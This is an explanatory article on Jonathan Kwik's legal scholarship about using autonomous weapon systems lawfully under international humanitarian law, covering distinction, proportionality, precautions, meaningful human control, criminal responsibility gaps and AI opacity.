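# Jonathan Kwik on the lawful use of autonomous weapons under humanitarian law

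## Who is Jonathan Kwik, and what question does the work try to answer?

Jonathan Kwik is a legal scholar at the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague. He studies the military use of artificial intelligence, particularly autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The main work is his *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), a monograph that grew out of his doctoral dissertation at the University of Amsterdam. It examines international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how the parties to a war may fight. States agree that IHL governs autonomous weapons, but it is much less clear what an officer in the field must do to comply with it, and this is the question Kwik tries to answer.

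In a 2024 post on Articles of War, a blog on military law, Kwik summarized the book under the same title and described the commander's situation. An operation is about to start, and the commander has an autonomous weapon that may have passed a long legal review or been smuggled hastily across a border. The commander must decide whether and how to use it, and what to find out first, with little time, patchy intelligence and no expertise in AI. IHL requires the commander to know enough to make a legal decision, but not to have an engineering degree.

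With older weapons, officers get much of that knowledge from experience. A reasonably seasoned officer can see that using a rocket launcher in a crowded street would put the people there at undue risk. But the same officer would not learn from any amount of experience that a reflection from a stained-glass window can make a normally reliable AWS fail. Kwik is concerned with data-driven AI, which is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such software can make mistakes because of things a person would hardly notice, such as snow, and no test programme can cover every input it might receive.

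### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Hammerton (2025) quotes in *LAWS Need Laws*. It covers systems that, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The law professor Kevin Jon Heller (2023) uses almost the same wording. Under this definition, a person still decides to send the weapon out, and can decide where and for how long, but nobody approves each target. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a fairly simple machine with a sensor and a trigger could meet it.

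In a student-magazine interview, Koene's *UvA PhD student* (2024), Kwik gave as examples the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radar and destroys it, and the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that Ukraine fires at Russian tanks. The Harpy fits the definition well, but the Javelin does not, since a soldier picks the tank before firing. Kwik acknowledged more generally that armies were then using only weapons that came close to full autonomy, and that the commanding officer still played a key part. Heller had made a stronger claim a few months earlier, writing that autonomous weapons are "no longer the stuff of science fiction". Some of this disagreement is about which weapons count as autonomous. It matters little for Kwik's project, because a commander about to launch a Harpy already faces the questions in the book.

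### The rules that already apply

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It applies to international armed conflicts, chiefly wars between states. Some military powers, including the United States, never ratified it but accept much of the same targeting law as customary law.

**Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 states the principle, and Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A soldier may shoot at an enemy rifleman in uniform but not at a farmer in the next field. Kwik told the University of Amsterdam (2024) that a system that looks for rifles and uniforms may classify a civilian as a soldier because of an unlucky combination of headgear and belt.

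**Proportionality** applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose an enemy supply truck, which is a military objective, stops beside a full hospital. A commander who expects a strike to kill dozens of patients may not order it, but may attack the same truck an hour later on an empty road. The test is what the commander could expect beforehand, not what actually happened. An officer who does not know how a weapon behaves near a hospital therefore has very little basis for judging whether an attack there would be proportionate.

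**Precautions** are the steps that Article 57 requires of those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Kwik gave the Asser Institute (2024) the example of a drone that works well for the first twenty-five minutes of a half-hour flight but might attack a hospital in the last five. A commander could avoid that risk by ordering the drone down after twenty minutes, but only if they had asked how it performs over time.

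**Weapons review** comes earlier and is the state's responsibility. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If an army buys a drone trained to recognise tanks from pictures taken in the desert, the reviewers should find out whether it can still tell a tank from a tractor under snow. The commander who later receives the drone probably took no part in the review, and has to rely on what the reviewers found and passed on.

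### Existing law instead of a ban

Kwik thinks the existing rules are abstract enough to cover new technology, so he does not ask for new ones. The duty to spare civilians, for example, is the same for a rifle, a missile, a cyberattack or an AWS. He thinks the difficulty lies in applying the rules, and that lawyers need to reinterpret them in light of what AI can and cannot do.

The second reason is more political. Kwik told the Asser Institute that it is "almost impossible" to prohibit the military use of AI, because its advantages are too great and armies already use it for targeting. Many disagree. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a new treaty banning autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), with which Kwik has often worked, also wants new law. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous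 weapons* (2026), it urged states to open negotiations that November on a new protocol.

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which the talks take place, failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler noted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). On 20 November 2026 they told their expert group to keep drafting a text until 2028 and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, although Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, had counted a large bloc in favour halfway through the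 conference.

So a commander today is still bound by the old rules, and probably will be for some years. That is a good argument for Kwik's project, but a weak one for the claim that a ban is impossible. Kwik himself pointed out to Koene that states prohibited biological and chemical weapons by treaty, and in the same interview he would not rule out international agreements on certain autonomous weapons. His position is milder than the phrase "almost impossible" suggests. A campaigner could still object that a good handbook for using these weapons makes them seem normal and a treaty harder to get. Kwik answers that studying the weapons to improve military procedures is more productive.

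The claim that existing law suffices also has a gap, which Kwik acknowledges. He thinks armed forces should have to give every commander access to technical knowledge, if only through an adviser who can explain a system's risks and settings. Commanders already have legal advisers, but Kwik told the University of Amsterdam that the law of war does not explicitly require armed forces to provide technical knowledge. One could try to read that requirement into the duty to take feasible precautions, since nobody can verify much with a tool they do not understand. Armies could also order it themselves, but neither approach is quite the same as a rule that binds every state.

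### Who does what

Kwik considers "using" the most important word in the book's title. Much of the legal literature deals with whether states should develop or permit autonomous weapons. Kwik starts after those decisions, because by then the commander cannot control much of what matters legally, including how reliable the weapon is, whether people can understand how it works, and how well it was reviewed.

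For this reason Kwik separates three roles. The deployer is the commander who decides whether and how to use an AWS. The operator handles the system. The providing entity, normally the state, supplies the weapon, along with the testing, accuracy figures and training that the deployer needs. Kwik assigns each legal test to the commander or the state, so that a commander does not spend scarce time on questions the state should have answered years before. This works only if the state does its part, because a deployer given poor accuracy figures can apply the law conscientiously and still get it wrong.

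Kwik also assumes that the commander wants to obey the law and needs to know how. This explains the book's practical form. It ends in three flowcharts that take the user through the legal tests for an attack and can lead to the instruction to reject the weapon. The flowcharts are useful to an officer who is prepared to follow that instruction, but they will not restrain one who has already decided to attack and is looking for paperwork to cover it. Military manuals generally rest on the same assumption of goodwill, which is reasonable for a guide, but it means that we cannot predict how armies will behave from the book's advice alone.

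### Career

Kwik comes from Indonesia and took two law degrees at the University of Groningen, the second in international criminal law and criminology. From 2016 to 2019 he taught international law at Soegijapranata Catholic University in Semarang. His first publications listed in the Asser Institute's profile *Dr Jonathan Kwik* date from those years and deal with reconciliation after the conflict in Ambon, in eastern Indonesia. An article on child soldiers in international criminal law followed. He turned to weapons later, with his doctorate in Amsterdam.

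Kwik noticed that many lawyers who write about military AI have little idea of how it works. He spent the first year of his doctorate studying only the technology and took first-year classes in computer engineering. His supervisors were Tom van Engers, with whom he also published on designing military devices that follow IHL; Terry Gill, a military law specialist; and Harmen van der Wilt, an international criminal law specialist. One article from this period, *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), tried to specify what the popular but vague demand for real human control over weapons requires. Kwik defended his dissertation on 14 February 2024 and received the degree cum laude.

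By then he had joined the Asser Institute, where he is attached to the ELSA Lab Defence project, which studies ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI. The institute has also hosted DILEMA, a project on building international law and ethics into military AI. Kwik's profile does not list him as a member of DILEMA, but his visible link to it is a 2025 chapter on assessing military AI repeatedly over successive deployments, in a volume edited by Bérénice Boutin, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Sadjad Soltanzadeh.

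When he defended the dissertation, Kwik hoped it would be a first step towards an AI counterpart of the Tallinn Manual, in which a group of experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. He is now on the drafting team for such a counterpart, the Manual on the International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare, a project that runs from 2025 to 2027. Such a manual does not bind states, but military lawyers can use it long before diplomats agree on a treaty.

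### Writing for practitioners

Kwik regards scholars and practitioners as partners with different amounts of time. An academic can spend months on a point of doctrine, while an officer or legal adviser needs the result in a usable form and can tell the academic what is feasible on a battlefield. Few commanders will read a monograph of more than four hundred pages, so alongside his journal articles Kwik writes short posts for blogs that military lawyers read.

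The oddest of them is *Hague, We Have a Problem* (2026), which Kwik wrote with Hendrik Mathis Drößler for Völkerrechtsblog. An alien ship enters Dutch airspace and destroys airbases and radars but spares civilians. In a bunker under the Peace Palace, a commander named Asser asks her legal adviser, Colonel Tobias, what she may shoot at. First they have to classify the conflict. The aliens have no territory, so they are probably not a state, and Asser settles on a non-international armed conflict, the category for fighting against organised groups. Tobias is less sure, because island states such as Tuvalu are trying to ensure that they remain states even if they lose their land to the sea.

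The ship itself carries fighters along with everyone else left of their civilisation. Asser decides that the non-fighters are legally civilian objects, not persons, and wants to treat the whole vessel as one military target. Tobias objects that the principle of distinction would still require her to strike only the smallest military parts she can separate from the rest. Classifying the non-fighters as objects also drastically changes the proportionality test, because damage to objects weighs far less than civilian deaths. The ship is meant to resemble cities where armies put military equipment in and around buildings full of people.

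The story's two characters, a commander in a hurry and an adviser with doubts, face a situation close to the one in Kwik's book, which also works through hypothetical attacks. Kwik and Drößler also argue that people who would quarrel over a real war, or refuse to discuss it, will argue freely about a fictional one. They base this on conversations they had about the story at conferences and over dinner. That is thin support for a teaching method, though the claim is plausible given how hard it is to hold a seminar on a current war.

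## How can a commander keep control of an autonomous weapon, and who answers if it goes wrong?

Diplomats usually answer the question of control with the phrase "meaningful human control". The NGO Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons review, introduced it in a 2013 paper on British policy, and by 2016 the ICRC was calling human control the overarching issue in the debate. Kwik traces this history in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons could both endorse the phrase, because hardly anyone wants a weapon outside human control and it committed them to very little. Article 36 had intended this, and its managing partner, Richard Moyes, called the phrase "a space for discussion and negotiation".

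The negotiators never defined "meaningful human control", and by 2015 the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre were warning that the phrase could become "an empty platitude". Lawyers also objected that nobody could test the claim, made by campaigners and the ICRC, that human control helps armies comply with IHL without knowing what that control consists of.

### Rebuilding the idea from other people's lists

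Kwik suspected that the rival definitions differed more in wording than in content. He first tested this on three of them, from Article 36, the ICRC and the legal scholar Marauhn. All three require, in some form, that whoever decides on an attack understand the weapon and its surroundings, and someone who understands them can also predict roughly what will happen. Marauhn's version leaves out accountability, but Kwik set that difference aside because he was looking for what the definitions shared.

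For the full study, Kwik collected statements that states, international organisations, NGOs and scholars made between 2013 and 2021. He included those that presented a condition as necessary or helpful for meaningful human control, and gave them equal weight regardless of who made them. He first sorted them into six "key elements" that Amanda Musco Eklund had identified in a 2020 report for the Swedish Defence Research Agency. As the material grew, he merged some of her categories and split others, and ended with five: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability.

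Eklund had noticed that people can better predict what a weapon will do if they understand it, understand where it will operate, and limit its use, but she did not take the observation further. Kwik searched the statements for causal links of this kind, looking for phrases such as "is a function of" and "would require", and drew each link as an arrow between two elements. The arrows follow the order in which military staff prepare an attack, so a commander who skips an early step cannot do the later ones properly.

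### One night's patrol

Suppose a captain has to stop enemy armour from reaching a bridge overnight. She has a drone that patrols a road and attacks armoured vehicles without a person approving each attack. Kwik would call her the deployer.

**Awareness** comes first. The captain needs to know what sensors the drone has, how often it makes mistakes and what kind. According to its test report, it sometimes mistook a combine harvester with a hot engine for an armoured vehicle. She also needs to know the area. Her scouts tell her that it is harvest time and that farmers work in the eastern fields until about eleven. She then has to use both kinds of knowledge to judge how this drone will behave among these farmers, in rain, or against an enemy who tries to fool it. Kwik compares this to artillery, where a good officer must be able to allow for the wind.

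**Weaponeering** is the choice of weapon, including the choice not to use the autonomous one. Kwik considers it the most powerful control a commander has, and even a commander who understands nothing about AI can use it. The captain sends soldiers with anti-tank missiles to the eastern stretch of road and keeps the drone for the western stretch, which runs through a disused quarry.

**Context control** means the limits she then sets. Some are settings in the drone, which may attack only vehicles moving in a column and may not keep learning during the mission, since that would make it less predictable. Others concern the mission. The drone flies over four kilometres of road between midnight and three, and soldiers close the farm track into the quarry. A short flight is safer than a long one because there is less time for something unforeseen to happen. Finally, a sergeant watches the drone's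 video and can call off an attack. Kwik calls this linked control. It is useful only if the radio link holds and the sergeant has enough time and information to tell a harvester from a troop carrier.

**Prediction** follows from what the captain has learned and the limits she has set. By now she should be able to say what the drone will probably do and whom it might hurt. She needs that estimate for the proportionality test. If she cannot make it, she should tighten the limits or choose another weapon.

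**Accountability** also follows from the earlier steps. If the drone kills a farmer, an investigator can ask what the captain knew and which of her decisions led to the death.

In the morning the captain reviews the footage and finds that the drone twice circled an abandoned cement mixer before moving on. Nobody was hurt, but she reports it, and the officer who uses the drone the next night knows about it beforehand. Few of Kwik's sources mention this last step of reviewing the weapon's performance after use. He added it because armies already assess an operation before they plan the next.

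### What agreement among sources can prove

Kwik's study gives every statement the same weight, which is a reasonable way to map a debate but a poor way to find the law. States make treaties, and their practice can create customary law if they follow it because they think the law requires it. A campaign group's position paper does neither, but it counts as much here as a statement by the United States. The rule for admitting statements also favours agreement, because people who reject the idea of meaningful human control had little reason to list its elements. Where the remaining sources differed, Kwik could usually reconcile their demands by describing them more generally.

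This did not work for linked control, because sources disagree on whether the law requires a human to take part in real time. Kwik kept linked control in the framework but warned of the disagreement. The open question matters a lot to the captain, because the answer determines whether the drone may carry on if the enemy jams the radio.

Kwik does not present the five elements as legal duties. He says the next step is to test them against IHL, for instance by asking how much reconnaissance the law demands before an attack. In public reports on the submitted draft of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, one of the journal's peer reviewers said that its only novelty lay in the synthesis and that the central diagram was a mess. That seems too harsh about the synthesis, because the causal links between the elements show a commander what to do first and what will go wrong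 later if she doesn't, which a list alone would not.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025), a transport researcher in Delft, objected that Kwik's framework includes too few people. Calvert took the operator to be its central figure, but that is the deployer, and the operator appears only when someone supervises the weapon. The criticism still holds, because designers, trainers and ministries all affect what the deployer can do. Kwik deliberately left them out to concentrate on the operational phase, and conceded that several of his elements depend on their earlier decisions.

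### The black box

The other peer reviewer called the article excellent and had only one criticism, that Kwik possibly underestimates the "black box" aspect of AI. A learned model can be so opaque that even its makers cannot tell how it gets from an image to a decision. Every later step in the chain depends on awareness, so the objection is more serious than the reviewer's friendly tone suggests.

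The published article does address opacity, perhaps partly in response. Kwik cites his earlier argument, made with Tom van Engers, that commanders cannot lawfully use a system at all if its lack of transparency leaves them without technical awareness. He also accepts that a commander can make up for poor understanding by setting much stricter limits. It is hard to hold both views without saying how much opacity makes a system unlawful to use.

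The second view is right about some limits and wrong about others. Restricting the drone to certain kinds of target helps only if the captain knows which objects it confuses with them. Restricting it to an empty quarry helps whatever the cause of the mistake, because there is nobody there to kill. The black box therefore weakens awareness and prediction more than it weakens limits on place and time, but most of the places where armies want to use weapons are not empty.

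### Learning from the first failure

Kwik later put much more weight on what nobody can know in advance. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025), he wrote that even careful users will meet surprises, not least because the tools meant to explain a model can mislead. His example is a drone that passed extensive tests, including tests with clothing commonly worn in the region. Over a month it kills several civilians because one traditional pattern, seen from a particular angle, causes it to make errors. Several platoons report similar incidents.

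Kwik considers the first of these deaths a genuine accident. He objects to the later ones because the other platoons could have changed how they used the drone, or stopped using it, if the first platoon had reported what happened and someone had passed the report on. His proposal, iterative assessment, would make the captain's review of the footage a procedure for the whole army, which would collect reports from each deployment, analyse them and adapt before the next.

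The second part of the procedure concerns the legal review of the weapon. The most basic review happens once, shortly before an army adopts the weapon. Britain, however, reviews weapons at several stages of procurement, and Belgium reopens a review when relevant new information turns up. A system that keeps learning in the field could make its review obsolete on the first day. Kwik thinks people often exaggerate this danger, since changing individual weights (the numbers inside the model) does not fundamentally alter its behaviour. But the changes are small and invisible, so it is hard to say when they add up to a weapon that needs a new review.

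Kwik calls all this best practice and does not claim that the law already requires it. Yet he also writes that the spirit of IHL imposes a duty to prevent such harm from recurring once the risk is knowable. A duty based on the spirit of the law is difficult to enforce. The nearest thing to a legal basis is the obligation in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I to take "constant care" to spare civilians, and he relies on it only under a more permissive reading.

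Lessons from the field also have to reach the captain as orders. Armies control force through rules of engagement, often selected from a numbered list, which tell troops when and how they may use it. The Asser Institute's *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence* announced a November 2024 workshop, led by Kwik and Bérénice Boutin, at which fifteen soldiers, technical specialists and researchers were to draft such rules for a fictional case. The workshop led to the institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy brief that Kwik wrote with Zwanenburg, Took and Aarts. The experts thought that the traditional rules remain fundamental, but that AI may need more flexible directives for each context. Boddens Hosang, a lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry, had earlier suggested that armies might eventually need rules for particular weapons.

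A rule for the weapon alone would not be enough for the captain, because permission to use autonomous drones doesn't take the harvest into account. A directive for this valley could forbid using the drone east of the quarry until the crops are in, and require a working radio link. Her superiors, who have more time and can consult engineers, would then make some of the hardest choices for her. But they would make them days ahead, without knowing where the farmers are tonight, so she still needs the authority to be stricter than her orders.

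### Who is guilty?

Suppose that, despite all this, a farmer takes a short cut through the quarry in a harvester and the drone kills him. People who see a responsibility gap argue that a criminal conviction requires both an act that caused the death and a guilty state of mind, and that no single person meets both conditions. The programmer knew the software but finished work on it years ago. The captain was in charge that night but did not foresee the mistake, and the drone picked the target.

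In 2022 Kwik thought that his framework solved this. Under it, the captain performed the act that caused the death when she chose the drone and set its limits, and she had the required knowledge from what she had learned beforehand. This reasoning works well against a captain who read about the harvesters in the test report and sent the drone into the harvest anyway. But Kwik also wrote that "accountability follows naturally" if a commander has carried out all the earlier steps properly. That conclusion is too hasty, because a captain who has done everything properly can give a full account of her decisions, and it will show that she committed no crime.

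Kwik returned to the problem in *The Conceptual Roots of the Criminal Responsibility Gap in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), published in the Melbourne Journal of International Law, and in the fifth part of the book. Laugrand's review of the book, *Jonathan Kwik, Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2025), summarised its argument. Kwik keeps his earlier view on causation, that the guilty act is the human decision to activate the weapon in particular circumstances, whatever the weapon then does on the battlefield.

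That means lawyers don't have to treat the drone as a kind of soldier. Commanders can be guilty of crimes they failed to prevent their troops from committing, but *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) points out that this doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed the crime and whom a court could punish.

Responsibility can also be spread among many people, which is known as the problem of many hands. Kwik told Koene that responsibility lies primarily with the commanding officer, who controls the weapon's use and can change its settings, but that he would blame the programmer if a racist programmer had made it target certain ethnic groups. That case is easy because one person did something terrible. Blame is harder to assign if a tester forgot about harvesters, a reviewer missed the omission and the captain had ten minutes to read the summary. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative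 and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, proposes looking at the errors of the whole system of people and machines, since a failure will probably come from several linked mistakes. This describes the accident better, but criminal courts convict individuals, and a chain of small mistakes may not include a crime.

### Known and unknown risks

The captain's state of mind is a harder problem than causation. If she wanted the farmer dead, or knew that the drone would kill him, the drone makes no difference to her guilt. According to Laugrand, Kwik sees no great obstacle with negligence either, where a court asks what a reasonable officer would have noticed. Conscious risk-taking is harder to deal with, because AI can make it impossible to tell what the risk is and how large it is.

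A captain who knows that a drone mistakes harvesters for armoured vehicles, and releases it among harvesters, takes a known risk. If the drone attacked because of a reflective strip on a harvester's cab, and nobody had ever seen that happen, the risk was unknown. What Kwik calls a generic risk lies between the two, where the captain knows only what everyone knows, that AI systems sometimes fail. If that knowledge were enough to make her reckless, so would be every officer whose autonomous weapon killed a civilian, but ignoring it entirely would let an army protect its officers by buying weapons that nobody understands.

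International criminal law rarely punishes negligence, so it leaves this gap in responsibility open. Bo (2022) explained in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a conviction for an unlawful attack requires some form of intent or knowledge. A careless commander might face a court martial at home without being guilty of a war crime.

Not knowing can therefore be useful, and Kwik devotes a chapter to what he calls manufactured ignorance. Commanders who could learn more about a weapon's risks, especially from earlier deployments, deliberately don't, for operational or practical reasons. Suppose the captain doesn't watch last night's footage because bad news might ground the drone. Iterative assessment would make this harder to get away with, since a prosecutor could point to the report in her inbox. But if her army never collects such reports, the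 prosecutor has no report to point to. The idea therefore works better against an officer who ignores available information than against an institution that never collects it. As long as iterative assessment is only best practice, the institution may not be breaking any clear rule.

### Can a gap be justified?

Some deaths will still be genuine accidents, and Kwik thinks nobody should go to prison for them. In the book he defines a genuine accident as a failure that happens despite all feasible precautions, or one that nobody could foresee despite due diligence or extensive training. Punishment requires fault, and as early as 2022 he wanted accountability to be just. If the captain had taken every precaution and a reflective strip nobody knew about set off the drone, convicting her would punish her for bad luck. Kwik thinks the gap in criminal liability is justified in such a case.

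Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should not use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and Human Rights Watch has used this responsibility gap to argue for a ban. Champagne goes further in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, arguing that responsibility gaps are undesirable by their nature, just as calamities are. He thinks critics of autonomous weapons don't have to explain what is wrong with a gap, because the word already implies it.

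This last argument depends partly on what "gap" means. If it means that someone ought to answer and cannot, a gap is bad, but Kwik could reply that an accident doesn't create one. If it means only that civilians died and no one is guilty of a crime, ordinary weapons create gaps too, for example when a shell with an undetectable fault lands on a house. Few people would ban artillery for that reason. Victims may also still have a legal claim after an acquittal. Pacholska, also of the Asser Institute, argues that military AI raises no unique problems for state responsibility, even where it makes individual guilt hard to establish. A state can owe compensation for violating IHL even if none of its officers goes to prison, though this helps victims only if the state admits the violation or a court can hear their claim.

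A better argument for a ban is that a ministry that buys ten thousand autonomous drones can be nearly certain that some will kill civilians in ways nobody can specify beforehand. The ministry has knowingly accepted those deaths, even though each captain whose drone fails this way is innocent. Iterative assessment would prevent many repeat accidents, but not the first accident caused by each new trigger. How much weight this argument should carry depends on how often such weapons fail unforeseeably compared with the soldiers and older weapons they replace, and neither side has good figures on that.

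## When does Kwik think an attack with an autonomous weapon is lawful?

Kwik's tests for a lawful attack all depend on someone being able to predict, at least roughly, what the weapon will do. This is very difficult with some AI systems, and Kwik studied the legal consequences before he wrote about human control.

### How armies end up with weapons they cannot explain

Kwik and Van Engers (2021) argued in *Algorithmic fog of war* that military needs push armies step by step towards opaque weapons, although armies do not set out to buy them.

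The first step is to automate. A remote-controlled drone already keeps the soldier out of danger, but it reacts only as fast as its operator and fails when the enemy jams the radio. A machine that acts alone avoids both problems. Competition also pushes armies to automate. Military planners often describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, an idea from the strategist John Boyd. The side that completes the loop faster should win, so when one army automates part of it, its opponent has to do the same.

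These advantages also determine where the weapon will operate. If the enemy is jamming the radio, friendly forces probably don't hold the area and may not have mapped it. It could be a city, where people move around while the software is calculating and some of them try to fool it. The machines that armies have already let act alone mostly worked in simpler places. Israel's Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, acted alone only at the border with Gaza, which is well mapped and changes little.

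Programmers cannot write rules for everything a machine might encounter in a hostile city. Some skills, like riding a bicycle, are hard to put into words, and people learn them by trying. Developers therefore use machine learning, although hand-written rules would let them know why the program acted as it did. In a deep neural network, thousands of artificial neurons may contribute to a result without any single one determining it. Even if engineers can interpret each model in a weapon, they may not understand what the models do together.

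This is a legal problem because applying IHL depends on people being able to foresee what a weapon will do. Before adopting a weapon, a state needs to know how reliable it is. Tests can produce an error rate, but engineers who cannot see what a model has learned may not notice that it recognises desert sand instead of tanks.

A commander has to estimate the civilian harm from an attack before launching it. Kwik and Van Engers want developers to find a neural network's weaknesses earlier and pass them on, and don't expect anyone to audit the network during combat. In the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because its developers had not looked hard enough for weaknesses and so could not warn the operators.

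After an attack, the state must find out what went wrong, keep it from happening again and sometimes prosecute. Kwik and Van Engers use an American case about high-frequency trading to show how opacity can protect the people who benefit from it. A court convicted a trader named Coscia, whose algorithm placed fake orders to manipulate the market, and relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for this function. If he had asked only for profit and the program had discovered the trick by itself, a conviction would have been much less likely.

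### What the argument proves

Kwik and Van Engers write in their introduction that AI with no degree of interpretability is inconsistent with states' obligations under IHL, but in their closing section they write only that "an argument could be made" that a state cannot use fully opaque systems and still comply fully. The weaker claim fits their evidence better. IHL doesn't explicitly ban opaque AI, and although they show that opacity makes several duties difficult or impossible to fulfil, they don't show that every use would break the law. Kwik relied on the stronger claim when he later cited the article for the view that commanders cannot lawfully use a system they don't understand.

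For partly opaque systems, they asked states to balance transparency and performance but did not say where the balance lay. In *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), they argue that IHL sets a minimum for both, and that states should prioritise performance once a system meets both minimums. According to the Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability* (2024), a simpler model is easier to understand but makes more mistakes, while a complex one makes it harder to hold its users to account.

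Say an army can choose among three models for recognising targets. The most accurate doesn't show how it reaches its results. The second is slightly less accurate but shows which parts of an image it relied on, and the third is easy to follow but often wrong. If the first is too opaque and the third too inaccurate, the army has to take the second. If all three meet the minimums for accuracy and explainability, it should take the first. So the chapter keeps the limit on full opacity and explains how to balance accuracy against explainability among models that meet both minimums. But its guidelines are qualitative, so an army that badly wants the first model will be tempted to set the minimum for explainability low.

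### The conditions written on the tin

A commander also needs to know whether an approved weapon will work where they plan to use it. Kwik introduced the intended operational environment (IOE) for this purpose. It states the conditions for which engineers designed and tested the weapon and lawyers reviewed it. In Articles of War, he gives the example of a system meant for use against regular forces in low- to medium-density towns and suburbs, by day and without extreme weather.

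A reviewer cannot test every input a weapon might receive, but can test it thoroughly under specific conditions, such as in suburbs by day. A commander who stays within those conditions can rely on the review without repeating it. Kwik and Van Engers had already noted in 2021 that reviewers may approve a weapon conditionally, with instructions on when and how to use it. With an IOE, programmers, reviewers and commanders all work from the same conditions.

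According to Laugrand, Kwik argues that using an autonomous weapon outside the scenarios it was designed for should in itself violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Laugrand adds that the same applies to using one without a human validating the targets beforehand. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly every autonomous weapon, so Kwik more probably means that human validation can make use outside those scenarios acceptable.

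As with firing blind, a commander who uses a weapon outside its IOE has no good grounds for believing that it will pick out military targets, even if it happens to do so. This argument is persuasive for a weapon designed for the desert but used in a city. It is less persuasive for one designed for daytime that is still flying ten minutes after sunset, when its performance may hardly have changed. The rule is Kwik's proposal, and a court might prefer to ask how much the conditions differed and what the commander knew about this.

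The state can also undermine the IOE by writing it so broadly that it excludes nothing, or by changing the software afterwards. Klonowska's thesis *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026) is about AI that supports military decisions, but the constant modifying and retraining she describes would be just as much of a problem for a weapon that has already passed its review.

Damian Copeland's book *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Brill Nijhoff) proposes a broader review, which would cover the law on weapons and any targeting rules that a weapon's autonomous functions affect. That makes sense for a machine that takes over part of the targeting. But reviewers cannot know who will be near a tank when it is attacked, so the commander still has to judge each attack.

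### Seven questions before launch

The second of the book's three flowcharts leads a commander and legal adviser through Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I.

The first question is whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful however the commander used it. The Yugoslavia tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system, as indiscriminate because nobody could aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. Many lawyers say even this test depends on where an army intends to use the weapon, since rockets that are too inaccurate for a city may be accurate enough against a large camp in open country.

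A weapon that passes this test can still be used indiscriminately. An army attacks indiscriminately if it bombs a whole neighbourhood because one flat contains weapons, even if the bombs are precise. A commander would make the same mistake by releasing an AWS where it cannot reliably tell targets from everything else.

Next the commander must decide what counts as one attack, because many duties under IHL apply to each attack. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Kwik groups engagements that are close together in time and space into one attack. He rejects treating every shot as an attack, because the commander would have to make a legal judgement before each one, which would make autonomous weapons impossible. He also rejects treating everything after activation as one attack, since a single judgement could then cover a very long list of targets.

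The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) gives the example of a commander who activates an AWS against a tank platoon at noon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the same system fires six shots at four tanks guarding the main routes into a city. Counting shots gives thirteen attacks and counting tanks gives eight, but Kwik's method gives five. The paper does not explain why, but presumably the platoon counts as one attack because its tanks were together, while the four tanks on separate roads count as four.

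The difference matters for proportionality, the fourth question. If the afternoon's strikes were one attack, the commander could weigh a family's death on the northern road against the value of destroying all four tanks. Because they are four attacks, the value of destroying the tank on that road has to justify the harm there. The commander also has to make this judgment before launch, for everything the weapon may do until someone can judge again.

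Precautions come fifth. In 2022 Kwik had not presented his elements of control as legal duties, but Laugrand reports that his book treats the limits on context as obligations under the principle of precautions. If an AWS cannot tell a tram from a tank, the commander has to confine it to an area without trams. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) offers some support for treating such limits as part of targeting. Sari describes target selection as a multi-stage process that gradually narrows a pool of candidates, and on that view a commander who excludes the tram lines has already done some of the selecting.

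The sixth question is whether someone can stop the attack, as the duty to cancel or suspend may require. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it lands within minutes, whereas a drone can patrol for hours, during which a school may fill with children. Attack scope determines how often the commander has to check again. If the radio link will not last until the next check, the obvious remedy is a shorter flight.

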